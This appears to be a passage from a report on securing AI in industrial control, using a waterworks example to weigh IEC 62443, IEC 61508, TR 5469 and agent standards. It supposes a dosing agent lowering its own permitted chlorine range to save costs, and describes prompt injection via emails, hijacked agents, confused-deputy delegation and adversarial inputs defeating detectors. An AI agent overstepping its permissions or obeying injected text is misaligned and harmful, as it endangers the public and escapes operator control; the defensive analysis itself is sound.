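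Even a well-designed detector can miss attacks. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.83 on SWaT but only 0.62 on WADI, a water distribution testbed, partly because 3 of WADI's 15 attacks changed readings by less than the normal noise of the process. This limits what any detector trained without labelled attacks can find. Attackers may also not have to alter the data. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) weakened network intrusion detectors by shifting the timing of the attack's own packets, although this worked only when the attack sent enough of them.

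Physical laws offer a check that doesn't depend on learning. If 100 cubic metres flow into a reservoir and 60 flow out, the reservoir must gain 40, whatever the sensors report. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, derived such rules automatically from clean plant data. On SWaT, five rules detected 12 of 35 attacks and nine rules detected 20. The researchers also used the rules to screen training data before a group of plants trained a shared detector. When some plants submitted attack records as normal data, screening with nine rules prevented 78% of the resulting loss in detection, averaged over five ways of combining the plants' contributions.

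The rules only cover what the plant measures. At 10,000 cubic metres a day, a dose of 1.2 milligrams per litre uses 12 kilograms of chlorine a day, so a scale under the chlorine tank would reveal a pump that delivers a different dose, but not that the river water needed twice as much. To detect that, the waterworks needs a measurement the attacker doesn't control, such as a hand-held test of the treated water. CISA similarly suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses. An operator could also set a narrower permitted range each morning from a laboratory sample. On the day of the storm, that range might be 2 to 2.8 milligrams per litre, and the controller would reject 1.2.

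These measures can enter through the risk assessment in IEC 62443 Part 3-2, but the standard's technical requirements don't include them. A team that considers the false summer day during that assessment can write the hand-held test into its specification. If the team overlooks it, it can buy components that meet every target in the dosing zone's vector and still be exposed.

### The difficulties on Belliardi's list

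Belliardi's May 2026 list of difficulties covers machine learning in general and autonomous agents in particular. Several of the difficulties are smaller for a fixed dosing model than for an agent.

Belliardi is concerned that probabilistic behaviour makes risk difficult to quantify. But Part 3-2 doesn't require a statistical estimate, and the team in the earlier example scored likelihood from 1 to 5 by judgment. The team could give the model's failure a likelihood of 5 and reduce the consequence instead. With a tolerated risk of 6, the consequence score would have to fall to 1, because 5 times 2 is 10. A fixed range of 0.8 to 3 milligrams would not achieve that, but a range that somebody adjusts every morning might.

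The draft amendment's requirement on deterministic output is about attacks, but its criterion for assessors is that the component "produces deterministic behaviour" for each output. If assessors read this literally, a language model that answers the same question differently each time would fail at every security level. The drafters probably didn't intend this and should resolve it before publication.

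Existing clauses help engineers reproduce an incident if the owner logs the right data. From security level 2, components must protect audit records from unauthorised changes. If those records include the model's version and input readings, an engineer can feed the same readings to the same version and will normally get the same dose. This doesn't work if the model runs in the supplier's cloud and the supplier has since replaced it, so the owner could ask the supplier to keep old versions for a set period.

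The draft treats a retrained model like any other update. From level 2, the component must check that the update is authentic before installing it, and the draft recommends automatic recovery to an earlier version if the update fails. The clauses include no test for side effects. A retrained model may handle storms better but cold mornings worse, so the supplier needs a fixed set of test cases that every version must pass. Going back to the earlier version would bring back the weakness that prompted the retraining. Until a new version is ready, the company can use a compensating measure, such as returning to the hand-written rule.

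A model that keeps learning in the plant fits the standard badly. Its weights change between updates, so an integrity check would either report a violation every day or have to ignore changes to the weights. The waterworks can avoid this by freezing the weights and retraining only at planned releases.

**Roles that change.** IEC 62443 assigns permissions to accounts in advance, and the dosing model has one account with one task. Its role changes only once, when the company lets it set the dose instead of only recommending it. The company should then repeat the risk assessment, because an operator can no longer catch a wrong dose before it reaches the pump. Assigning permissions in advance is much harder for agents that choose their own tasks.

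An auditor can still check who had access to the model's weights, whether someone signed them and which connections the firewall allows. IEC 62443 requires no more than that, and has never required an explanation of why a controller produced a particular output. An engineer could work that out for a hand-written program, but a model can pass the audit even if nobody can explain its output. Belliardi suggests logging decisions and documenting their rationale, but a rationale that a model writes for itself may not be the real reason for its output. CISA considers it an open question whether current tools for explaining models are adequate for industrial plants.

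The list also includes incompletely vetted components from many sources, and testing that is "still in its infancy". Part 4-1 already makes suppliers responsible for the security of their development process, so a supplier who downloads a pre-trained model can't simply blame its publisher for security flaws. The lack of good tests is a more serious problem because several of the solutions above depend on them.

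The list of projects supports Belliardi's personal view that security standards for AI-heavy manufacturing are behind the safety ones. The safety groups are working on a three-part AI standard, and there is no security equivalent. Belliardi adds that functional safety itself needs security. If an attacker can alter a safety system, even a carefully calculated failure rate no longer matters. Without standards, according to Belliardi, successful AI projects rely on expensive, fragile custom work that doesn't transfer to the next plant.

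### Is IEC 62443 a sound base?

ISA, whose committee drafts most of the IEC 62443 series, thinks the standards still work when a component uses machine learning. ISA's *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, a position paper from November 2025, calls them a "flexible and comprehensive framework" against current and future vulnerabilities. In its announcement of the paper, ISA (2025) went a little further, saying the series has a key role in keeping AI systems transparent, secure and reliable.

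The position paper itself contains the main reasons for doubt. It describes large models as essentially black boxes and lists "genuinely new forms of attack", such as data poisoning and prompt injection. It also acknowledges that AI lacks clear standards and a well-established assurance regime. ISA doesn't explain which clauses of IEC 62443 would deal with the new attacks. That is understandable in a short policy statement, but it gives a plant engineer little practical guidance.

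In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners found that current international AI standards are "broadly aligned" to IT environments, and they named the lack of AI standards for industrial plants as a challenge. The AI standards they list as a starting point all come from ETSI. They also expect owners to bring AI systems into their existing security frameworks, so they are not asking anyone to discard IEC 62443.

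The two positions are compatible because ISA is describing an industrial standard without an AI part, and the agencies are describing AI standards without an industrial part. For the dosing model, ISA is right about logins, permissions, zones, updates and backups, which probably stop most of the attacks a small waterworks will face. But "comprehensive" is too strong, because a supplier can meet all the technical requirements without anyone asking where the training data came from or how the model responds to four plausible but false inputs.

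Mapping each requirement to the parts of an AI system could close part of the gap, but no clause-by-clause mapping seems to exist yet. ISAGCA's guest article *AI and Machine Learning in Automation* comes closest. It recommends sensible measures, including isolating AI systems from critical control networks and being able to restore earlier versions of a model. However, it mentions IEC 62443 only as an example of a standard to comply with, and doesn't link any of the measures to a requirement.

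When connected devices no longer fitted the series, the IEC published Part 1-6, which explains how to apply the existing requirements to them. IEC (2025) describes it as interim guidance and input to the revision of the other parts. An equivalent for AI could start from the draft amendment to Part 4-2, which already lists the evidence a supplier should provide for each requirement. Adding weights and training data to the list for integrity, and the model's version to the component inventory, would take a few lines. A requirement on believable false readings would take much longer, because the committee would first have to agree on how to test it.

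## Can AI be trusted with a safety function?

Functional safety engineers have struggled with testing for much longer than security engineers have. Their main standard, IEC 61508, sets numerical limits on how often a safety system may fail, so engineers can work out how much testing a learned component would need before anyone's life depended on it.

### Safety functions and integrity levels

A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular dangerous event threatens. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) gives the emergency stop as an example. The waterworks has a safety function in its chlorine store, where a gas detector senses a leak, a safety controller evaluates the reading, and a valve cuts off the supply.

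IEC 61508 grades such functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) describes a SIL as a target probability of dangerous failure for a defined safety function. The grade therefore covers the whole chain from detector to valve, and only dangerous failures count toward it. A valve staying open during a leak counts, but a valve closing on a false alarm does not, even though the town loses its chlorine supply.

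For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the limit is on the average probability that it fails when needed. For a function that acts more often or continuously, the limit is on dangerous failures per hour. The table also shows how much failure-free testing it takes to demonstrate each level with 95% confidence, as derived in the next part.

| SIL | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
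|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 29 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 299 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 2,995 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 29,956 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |

Engineers can usually calculate the failure probability of conventional hardware from the failure rates of its parts, without this testing. Suppose the detector, controller and valve together develop an undetected dangerous fault once in a million hours. The waterworks tests the chain once a year, or every 8,760 hours, so a fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average. The probability that the chain is broken when a leak occurs is about 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0044, which is within SIL 2.

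The calculation works because parts fail at random and at known rates, but it can't be applied to design errors, since a program that mishandles a certain reading will mishandle it every time. IEC 61508 calls such faults systematic and sets development methods that become stricter as the SIL rises, instead of assigning the faults a rate. A trained model's errors are also systematic, but these methods depend on a written specification and code that a reviewer can follow, and a model has neither.

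The standard contains little about AI. *AI at work* (2021) points to a table of software techniques in which using AI to correct faults is "neither recommended nor not recommended" at SIL 1 and advised against at the three higher levels.

Deciding which safety integrity level (SIL) an AI system needs is much easier than showing that the model reaches it. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains that the analysis used to determine the SIL treats any control system as a black box and looks only at the consequences of its faults, so the same method works for AI.

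### How many tests does it take?

Suppose the water company wants to replace the gas detector with a model that uses microphones to detect the hiss of a leak in the chlorine pipes before the gas spreads. Nobody knows the model's failure rate, so the engineers stage leaks with compressed air and count how many it misses.

If the model misses a fraction *p* of leaks, the probability that it catches *n* independent leaks in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 299, this is 0.0495, so a model just too unreliable for SIL 2 would pass 299 tests by luck less than 5% of the time. If the model catches all 299 leaks, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 0.01. For small *p*, the number of tests needed is roughly 3 divided by *p*, so each higher SIL takes about ten times as many tests.

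For a function in continuous use, testing is counted in hours rather than demands. The probability of *T* failure-free hours at a failure rate λ is e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5% when *T* is about 3 divided by λ. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one failure per million hours therefore takes about 3 million hours without a failure, which is 342 years for one installation or about 3.4 years for 100 identical ones.

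At one staged leak per working day, the SIL 2 test takes about 14 months and the SIL 3 test 12 years. In practice it takes longer, for several reasons:

- A single missed leak raises the required total from 299 to 473.
- The model has to share the limit with the hardware. If the microphones, controller and valve already account for 0.0044, the model may use only the remaining 0.0056, which takes about 530 leaks.
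- The tests have to be independent. Fifty recordings of the same hiss at the same joint are worth little more than one.
- Every retraining starts the count again.

Simulation can supply many more test cases. Egawa and Mariani recommend it for stress tests, with physical tests to check that the simulator is realistic and to find unforeseen hazards. But the engineers' safety claims can then be only as strong as their evidence for the simulator. The tests must also resemble the conditions the model will meet, which can change as the plant changes over the years. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) argues for also testing models on inputs outside the range of their training data.

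### Why the sum fails against an attacker

The calculation assumes that future leaks will occur under the same mix of conditions as the tests. This is a reasonable approximation for accidents, but an attacker can choose the conditions.

Suppose the model misses a leak only when a nearby pump runs at one particular speed, which happens in 1 leak out of 2,000. Its failure probability is 0.0005, much better than SIL 2 requires, and it has an 86% chance of passing the 299 tests. But an attacker who knows about the weakness and can set the pump's speed over the network can run it at that speed and then damage a pipe, and the model will miss the leak every time. Even 2,995 random tests would have a 22% chance of missing the weakness. Evasion techniques, unlike random testing, are designed to find such weak spots.

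The conventional detector is much easier to check because its rule has a single input, the gas concentration, and an engineer can verify the rule for every possible value. An attacker would have to tamper with the sensor or the controller's program to defeat the detector, and IEC 62443 has requirements to protect against both.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, makes a similar distinction. India's identical edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), refers readers to IEC 62443 and other security standards for inputs that corrupt the running software, such as those that cause buffer overflows. It states that following existing standards is not enough for inputs that make a model compute the wrong answer while the software runs normally. It recommends evaluating how such an attack would affect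 safety before choosing countermeasures, and allows protection to be omitted in some cases where the attack could harm only the possible attackers.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts AI by its role and by how well engineers can verify it. The role determines the usage level:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | The microphone model closes the valve in place of the gas detector |
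| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A model reports that the gas detector is wearing out |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the program that closes the valve |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | An AI tool searches that program for errors |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The dosing model, whose mistakes make a safety limit act more often |
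| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it cannot affect it | A model that predicts when to order more chlorine |

The second scale is the technology class. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards, such as a simple linear formula with hand-set parameters. For Class II, existing standards cover only part of the work, but additional methods can cover the rest. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. One system can contain components of different classes. The software libraries under a neural network can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely Class II or III.

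At level D, existing standards suffice for all three classes, and the model may keep learning in operation. At levels A1 to C, learning has to stop before the model goes into use. At these levels, Class I needs only the existing standards, Class II needs additional requirements, and TR 5469 offers no solution for Class III.

For Class II, engineers define the properties they want at three stages: collecting the data, training the model, and producing outputs. They then choose methods and acceptance criteria for each. The test data should include every safety-relevant scenario in the hazard analysis, such as a slow leak or a burst pipe. The data should also cover reasonable variations of each scenario, such as a leak during heavy rain, in sufficient number and diversity. The model should give the same answer for inputs that a person would group together. This evidence complements the count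 of failure-free tests, because a team could pass 299 tests without testing a slow leak.

The assigned level matters, and it isn't always obvious. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a model that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to operators. An independent emergency shutdown with conventional logic serves as the safety function. The paper assigns the model to level D, which permits online updating, but level C seems a better fit. An example of level C in TR 5469 is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. Operators who trust a wrong prediction may fail to ventilate in time, and the shutdown would then have to act when it otherwise wouldn't.

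### From TR 5469 to ISO/IEC TS 22440

As a Technical Report, TR 5469 cannot set the additional requirements that a Class II model needs. A series of Technical Specifications is to replace it:

- ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, Requirements
- ISO/IEC TS 22440-2, Guidance
- ISO/IEC TS 22440-3, Examples of application

The joint working group of SC 65A and SC 42, known as JWG 21 in SC 65A and JWG 4 in SC 42, is writing all three. The work began as a single document, which BSI's *GEL/65/1* lists as a proposal from June 2023. That project ended in May 2024, still at the working-draft stage, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*. Germany's project record for Part 1, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, dates from February 2025.

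The comment period for ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3, the committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the document's entry. In May, Belliardi listed all three parts as in progress, without "TS" in their designations. Each part still has to pass a ballot, and suppliers cannot yet claim conformity to any of them.

The scope covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Engineers are to use Part 1 together with the functional safety standards that already apply to their work, so it won't replace IEC 61508. According to BSI, the series includes "general considerations" on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system, which suggests that it won't contain detailed requirements for defending against attackers.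 The same working group is drafting ISO/IEC 25223, on measuring the uncertainty of AI outputs. A safety system could use such measurements to determine when to ignore a model's output.

### Keeping the model inside limits

Many designs avoid proving that a model is safe by relying on something simpler to limit the harm it can do. Egawa and Mariani describe three patterns from the draft of TR 5469:

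- With a back-up, a detection mechanism watches for unsafe conditions and switches to a conventional function, which may simply do nothing.
- With supervision, a separate function restricts the model to a safe set of actions.
- With redundancy, several models vote. It is intended for cases where engineers have neither a back-up nor known limits.

The waterworks can use supervision for chlorine dosing. The model proposes a dose, and a separate safety controller checks it against the permitted range. If the dose is outside the range, the controller uses the hand-written dosing rule instead. Only the safety controller, the pump and any other part needed to enforce the limits have to meet the SIL. The model's server must not be able to change the limits, so the safety controller should run on a separate computer. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* explains that the failure of a function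 with a lower SIL must not be able to disable one with a higher SIL.

A bad model can still weaken this protection. Suppose the dose limit fails dangerously twice in a million hours and the company tests it once a year. Its average probability of failure on demand is 0.0088, just within SIL 2, but that rating assumes the limit rarely has to act. If the model proposes an excessive dose every week, the hourly failure-rate limits apply instead, and two failures in a million hours is only SIL 1. The company should count how often the dose limit acts and treat a rising number as a fault in the model.

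The limit also has to be in the right place. In the storm example, the dangerously low dose was inside the permitted range. According to TR 5469, a technical supervisor may not be feasible for highly complex decisions. A human supervisor is an alternative, but can add risks. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from an autonomous car because it is driving slowly, without realising there is black ice on the road.

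Redundancy has a similar weakness, because the models can fail together. If two models each miss 1 leak in 100 and their errors are unrelated, both miss 1 leak in 10,000. If a tenth of each model's misses have a shared cause, such as the same gap in the training data, both miss about 1 in 900. Using different teams, training data and sensors reduces the overlap. However, inputs crafted to fool one model often fool others, so an attacker may cause both to fail at once.

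### When security and safety get in each other's way

Some security measures make a safety function less reliable. For example, a limit on failed logins could let an attacker lock operators out during a leak by entering wrong passwords, so IEC 62443 allows exceptions at operator workstations. A physical emergency stop button avoids this conflict because it needs no login, and a locked control room protects it from outsiders.

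The security team wants to install software updates quickly, but the safety team has to check that the changed controller still works before relying on it again. Until then, the plant has to either run with a known vulnerability or rely on an unchecked safety function.

Safety measures can also help an attacker. The chlorine valve closes when the detector reports gas, so anyone who can fake that reading can stop the town's chlorine supply even though the safety function is working as designed.

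With machine learning, the conflict between safety and security can arise inside the model, because adversarial training usually reduces accuracy. If the microphone model misses 0.8% of ordinary leaks before this training and 1.5% afterwards, it drops from the SIL 2 range to SIL 1, even though it is harder to fool. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of TR 5469 acknowledges that the properties that make a system resilient to attack can conflict with those that make it safe, but leaves the matter to wider decisions about whether the system is suitable.

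IEC TR 63069, the Technical Report on combining safety and security, treats them as separate domains, each with its own risk assessment. Both assessments feed into a higher-level one that includes an analysis of the trade-offs. The report assigns foreseeable misuse, such as a technician propping open the door of the chlorine store, to safety and deliberate attacks to security.

The report defines a "security environment" as an area where all relevant security measures are "in place and effective". Inside it, safety engineers can largely calculate failure rates as if there were no attackers. This division of work makes sense for the conventional controller but suits the microphone model less well, because anyone who can make a noise near the chlorine store can influence the model's input, and no firewall prevents that.

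WG 20, the TC 65 group on safety and security, is writing the replacement, IEC TS 63069, with ISA84, the ISA committee on safety systems in the process industries. According to Belliardi's list, the new title is "Framework for safety and security", where the Technical Report has "functional safety". The change may mean a wider scope, but the IEC has not published the text. The Technical Report is still in use, and a review confirmed its European edition in February 2026.

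The draft of IEC 62443-1-1, as Belliardi quotes it, likewise requires safety teams to include cybersecurity in their hazard analysis and throughout the safety life cycle, and security programmes to consider the effects on safety. In the waterworks, the safety and security teams would have to discuss what happens if somebody fakes a leak.

### The case for and against

The best reason to use AI in a safety function is that it can detect hazards that conventional equipment cannot. For example, a camera with a trained model may recognise a person behind a machine, whereas a light barrier detects only that something has crossed a line. Even a SIL 3 controller cannot protect against a hazard its sensors don't detect. TR 5469 likewise treats AI as a possible source of new risk-reduction methods, and its stated purpose is to help developers use AI in safety functions.

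A model that misses fewer than 1 leak in 10 could also help a great deal as an additional layer, and the engineers can demonstrate that miss rate with 29 staged leaks. Suppose they keep the gas detector and let the microphone model close the valve as well. If the detector accounts for half of the original failure probability of 0.0044, and the model catches nine in ten of the leaks the detector misses, that half falls from 0.0022 to 0.0002 and the total falls to 0.0024.

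The main argument against trusting AI with a safety function is that its safety is hard to prove. Class III AI has no accepted methods for doing so, SIL 3 requires thousands of independent tests, and neither kind of evidence covers an attacker who chooses the inputs. CISA and its partner agencies warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure. They are most definite that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own and can give operators plausible but false information.

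That advice is a year old, and language models have improved since. Greater reliability weakens the agencies' argument, but a plant still needs evidence that a model is reliable enough for a given SIL. If the supplier replaces the model every few months, the plant has to repeat its tests each time. Response time also matters, because a shutdown may have to happen within a fraction of a second. The advice still seems right for decisions on which a SIL depends. It is less persuasive against using a language model to draft a hazard analysis for engineers to check, which the agencies' wording doesn't clearly rule out.

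For now, the safest arrangement is to let a model trigger the safe state but never cancel or delay it. If an attacker stops the microphone model from detecting leaks, the gas detector still works and the failure probability returns to 0.0044, its value without the model. This arrangement causes more false alarms, which CISA warns distract operators and cause unnecessary downtime. An attacker could also play a recording of a leak outside the chlorine store and cut off the supply. The water company could have the model sound an alarm and leave the valve to the operator, but the valve would then close later in a real leak.

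## What do the standards say about autonomous agents?

The dosing model in the waterworks has one account and one task. Suppose in the third year the water company replaces it with a language-model agent whose goal is to keep the treated water within limits at the lowest chemical cost. The agent reads the sensors, the weather forecast, the maintenance log and emails from the chlorine supplier. It can set the dose, order chlorine and send requests to a second agent run by the pump supplier. It decides for itself which of these actions to take on a given day.

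Engineers used the word "agent" long before language models, and the IEC's new series on agents covers both the older and newer kinds. In a classical multi-agent system, each pump might have its own program, and the programs would exchange messages to decide which pumps run. These programs follow hand-written rules and use a fixed message format, so they are much easier to check than an agent that reads free text and plans its own steps.

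### IEC 63718 and the German guideline behind it

WG 31, the TC 65 working group on industrial agents, is writing the IEC 63718 series. Its mandate includes both software-only agents and agents that combine software with hardware, according to *AI robots in industrial automation* (Naden, 2026), an article for the IEC's magazine. In the article, the group's convenor, Christoph Legat, describes the series as the first comprehensive, vendor-neutral framework for industrial agents.

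Much of the plan comes from VDI/VDE 2653, a guideline from two German engineering associations. VDI/VDE's *Multi agent systems in industrial automation* (2010) was the first edition of the part on fundamentals. The current edition, VDI/VDE's *Multi-agent systems in industrial automation* (2018), explains what an agent is and offers "decision support" to companies considering such systems. The scope of Part 1 of the IEC's *Agents in industrial automation* includes the same explanation and a "decision aid" for the same companies. In 2018 VDI/VDE also published a part on choosing development methods and software platforms. VDI/VDE's *Agentensysteme in der Automatisierungstechnik* (2020) covers applications, and VDI/VDE's *Multi-agent systems in industrial automation* (2022) collects design patterns for field-level control and energy systems.

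In May 2026 Belliardi listed the IEC parts in the German order, with a fifth part on performance indicators at the end. WG 31 has since moved the use cases forward:

| Planned IEC part | German counterpart | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals (Part 1) | Part 1 | WG 31 is drafting it |
| Use cases (Part 2) | Part 3 | Proposed as a Technical Specification; voting closed on 23 October 2026 |
| Development | Part 2 | In preparation |
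| Design patterns | Part 4 | In preparation |
| Quality indicators | None | In preparation |

Part 1 had become a project by January 2026, when Serbia's standards body registered ISS's *Agents in industrial automation* (2026) for identical adoption. The 36-month limit would give WG 31 until about the end of 2028 to reach the approval stage.

No part contains security requirements yet. The scope of Part 1 doesn't mention security, and neither does the IEC's scope for Part 2, which describes the business context and technical side of each use case. *Autonomous Agents in Control* (Legat, 2026) gives an open-ended list of industry's special demands, which includes auditability, explainability, safety and reliability but not cybersecurity. For security, Naden's article refers readers to IEC 62443 and ISO/IEC 27090.

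WG 31 could still add such requirements, and Belliardi says security and safety considerations are "needed from the start" of the series. Germany's committee on IT security in automation handles the country's work on WG 31, according to DKE's *Industrial Agent and Multi-Agent Systems*, so German security specialists will see the drafts. But the series begins with fundamentals and use cases, so security requirements will probably come late, and companies are already installing agents.

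### The parallel work at IEEE and NIST

IEEE, a worldwide association of engineers that also publishes standards, has a competing project, P3945, which it authorised on 12 February 2026 under the title *Standard for a System Architecture of Industrial Intelligent Agents* (2026). P3945 defines types of agents, their roles and how they exchange data, and connects them to IEC 62264, the standard on linking control systems with business systems. One sub-project, P3945.1, covers messages between agents from different suppliers, including how an agent advertises its capabilities and how others find it. Another, P3945.2, covers an agent's access to tools, data and control systems.

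The IEEE projects address security more clearly than IEC 63718 does. The scope of P3945.2 calls for "secure, interoperable, and auditable interaction" between an agent and its tools, and P3945.1 provides for conformance tests. Both standards are unfinished, though, and the word "secure" in a scope doesn't specify what a supplier should build. A third sub-project, IEEE's *Standard for Classification and Maturity Assessment of Industrial Intelligent Agents* (2026), would grade how ready an agent is for use in a factory. IEEE had already published recommendations on connecting software agents to low-level automation devices (IEEE, 2021). The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is also studying agents in industrial networks and plans to finish in late 2027, according to ITU's *Requirements and framework for AI agent system in industrial IoT environment*.

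NIST approaches agents through security and says little about factories. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs an agent standards initiative that supports US participation in international standards bodies, the development of open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity, according to CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026). A second NIST centre, the NCCoE, works on how computer systems should identify agents and decide what they may do. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments on that project in February, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and received more than 600.

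On 27 October the project published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). Every agent should have an accountable identity that people can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its own actions. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't yet fully meet all ten principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. A practice guide with worked examples is to follow. The project is still collecting comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and NIST's security overlays for agents are also unfinished.

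The February paper limits the first phase to agents inside a company and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. In the waterworks, that phase would help with the company's own dosing agent but might not help with the pump supplier's agent, which the company doesn't control.

### Where IEC 62443 comes closest

An agent raises five problems for a security standard that a fixed dosing model mostly avoids. IEC 62443 has a requirement near most of them:

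| What the agent adds | Nearest requirement in IEC 62443 | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Its own identity and credentials | Identification and authentication of software | Most of the way, if nobody lends the agent a personal login |
| Permission to use tools | Authorisation, under use control | Limits each tool separately, but misses risky combinations |
| Instructions arriving through data | Input validation, and limits on mobile code | Hardly at all, because ordinary sentences pass both |
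| Messages between agents | Communication integrity and restricted data flow | Confirms the sender, even if someone has hijacked it |
| Delegation | Authorisation, and the record of who did what | Identifies only the last account in the chain |

**Identity and credentials.** An agent with its own account fits the existing rules on authenticating software. In practice, many people give agents their personal passwords instead, a habit NIST's *Back to the Future* criticizes. If a shift supervisor at the waterworks did this and the agent changed the dose while she was asleep, the log would record the change as hers. The controller can distinguish between accounts, but it cannot detect whether a person or a program is using one.

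Some agents also receive permanent keys to other services, and anyone who finds a key can use it. NIST recommends short-lived credentials that are valid only for a narrow purpose. These suit agents that exist for only a few minutes, but an owner who manages accounts by hand would struggle to keep up. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a common login standard, told NIST that the identity infrastructure agents depend on is still maturing.

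**Permission to use tools.** A conventional service account does a narrow task defined in advance. An agent breaks its goal into steps while it runs and picks the tools it judges suitable, so its real scope can be different every time, as the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, points out. The group adds that six cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries named excessive privileges as a primary concern in their May 2026 guidance on agents. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can grant an agent only the permissions it needs when its actions may not be fully predictable, but they leave the question open.

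Permissions that are reasonable separately can also be a problem together. The dosing agent is allowed to read the chlorine supplier's emails and to set the dose, so anyone who can send an email might be able to influence the dose. A reviewer who checks the permissions one at a time would miss this. A risk assessment team using IEC 62443 Part 3-2 could catch it by treating the agent as a conduit, because the agent carries information from the office zone into the dosing zone. The team would then ask what may pass through the agent, and might decide that one agent should read the emails and another should set the dose.

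Input validation doesn't catch a command hidden in a maintenance note, because the note is valid text. The closest requirement in Part 3-3 covers mobile code and lets an owner restrict scripts, macros and similar programs that arrive from elsewhere. Its reasoning fits prompt injection well, since both involve outside content that can make a system act. But a sentence in an email isn't a program, so the requirement doesn't apply as written. Another requirement, though not written for this purpose, also helps. A control system must be able to block general messages such as email from outside, which closes one channel for hidden commands if the agent runs inside the control system.

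Booth and colleagues propose tracking where an agent's inputs came from and using that to decide what it may do. The waterworks could apply a simple version in which the agent loses permission to change the dose as soon as it reads anything from outside the company, until an operator restores that permission. This rule works even if the agent cannot recognise the malicious instruction.

**Messages between agents.** IEC 62443 can ensure that a message comes from the pump supplier's agent and that nobody altered it on the way. If an attacker has hijacked that agent, its harmful requests will pass both checks. Under IEC 62443, the owner also decides in advance which zones may communicate. Legat's plan for IEC 63718 includes "dynamic coalition formation", in which agents form temporary groups for a task, so the list of permitted connections would have to change with the groups. According to Belliardi,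 engineers haven't yet fully tried out the protocols for communication between agents. Until they have, a small company could restrict the two agents to a few fixed message types that a firewall can check, such as a request for a pump's status.

When agents delegate tasks, each request should carry less authority than the one before. For example, the operator may ask the dosing agent to prepare for a storm, and the dosing agent may then ask the supplier's agent to check the pumps. Office software already has a partial solution in OAuth 2.0, a standard under which a program receives a token stating what it may do on someone's behalf. NIST describes extensions that would carry this information along a chain of agents and reduce the permissions at each step.

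IEC 62443 has no equivalent, because its permissions belong to accounts. Suppose the supplier's agent, which may not change the dose, asks the dosing agent to lower it. The controller accepts the command because it comes from an account with the right permission. Security engineers call the dosing agent a "confused deputy", meaning a program that misuses its authority at the request of someone with less. The record of the action is also limited, because the requirement to establish who took an action covers software only at level 4. Biometric Update reports that NIST thinks stopping a confused deputy takes several of the ten principles together, including least privilege and access decisions that don't depend on the agent's judgment.

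### When there is no attacker

An agent can also exceed its authority without anyone trying to misuse it. Suppose the dosing agent lowers the bottom of the permitted range so that it can use less chlorine and cut chemical costs. Nobody has sent it a malicious email or stolen a password, and its software has no fault in the usual sense.

Security standards mostly assume an attacker. ISO/IEC 27090 covers threats and compromises, and prEN 18282, the draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI, covers malicious third parties. IEC 62443 is broader, because the draft definition in Part 1-1 includes unauthorised and accidental changes, whoever makes them. The agent's change to the permitted range is therefore a security failure under that standard, and ordinary access control could prevent it.

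The security levels, which grade attackers by their skills, resources and motivation, fit autonomous agents less well. The agent does not intend harm, which suggests level 1, but it may know as much about industrial controllers as a level 3 attacker and can try many approaches quickly, so no level in the table describes it.

Even the broad definition misses an agent that chooses a harmful dose within its permitted range, because the agent has made no unauthorised change. Functional safety can help, since a separate safety function limits the dose whatever the reason for it. But functional safety concerns injury and damage to health, so it would not cover an agent that orders a year's supply of chlorine or sends plant data to a stranger.

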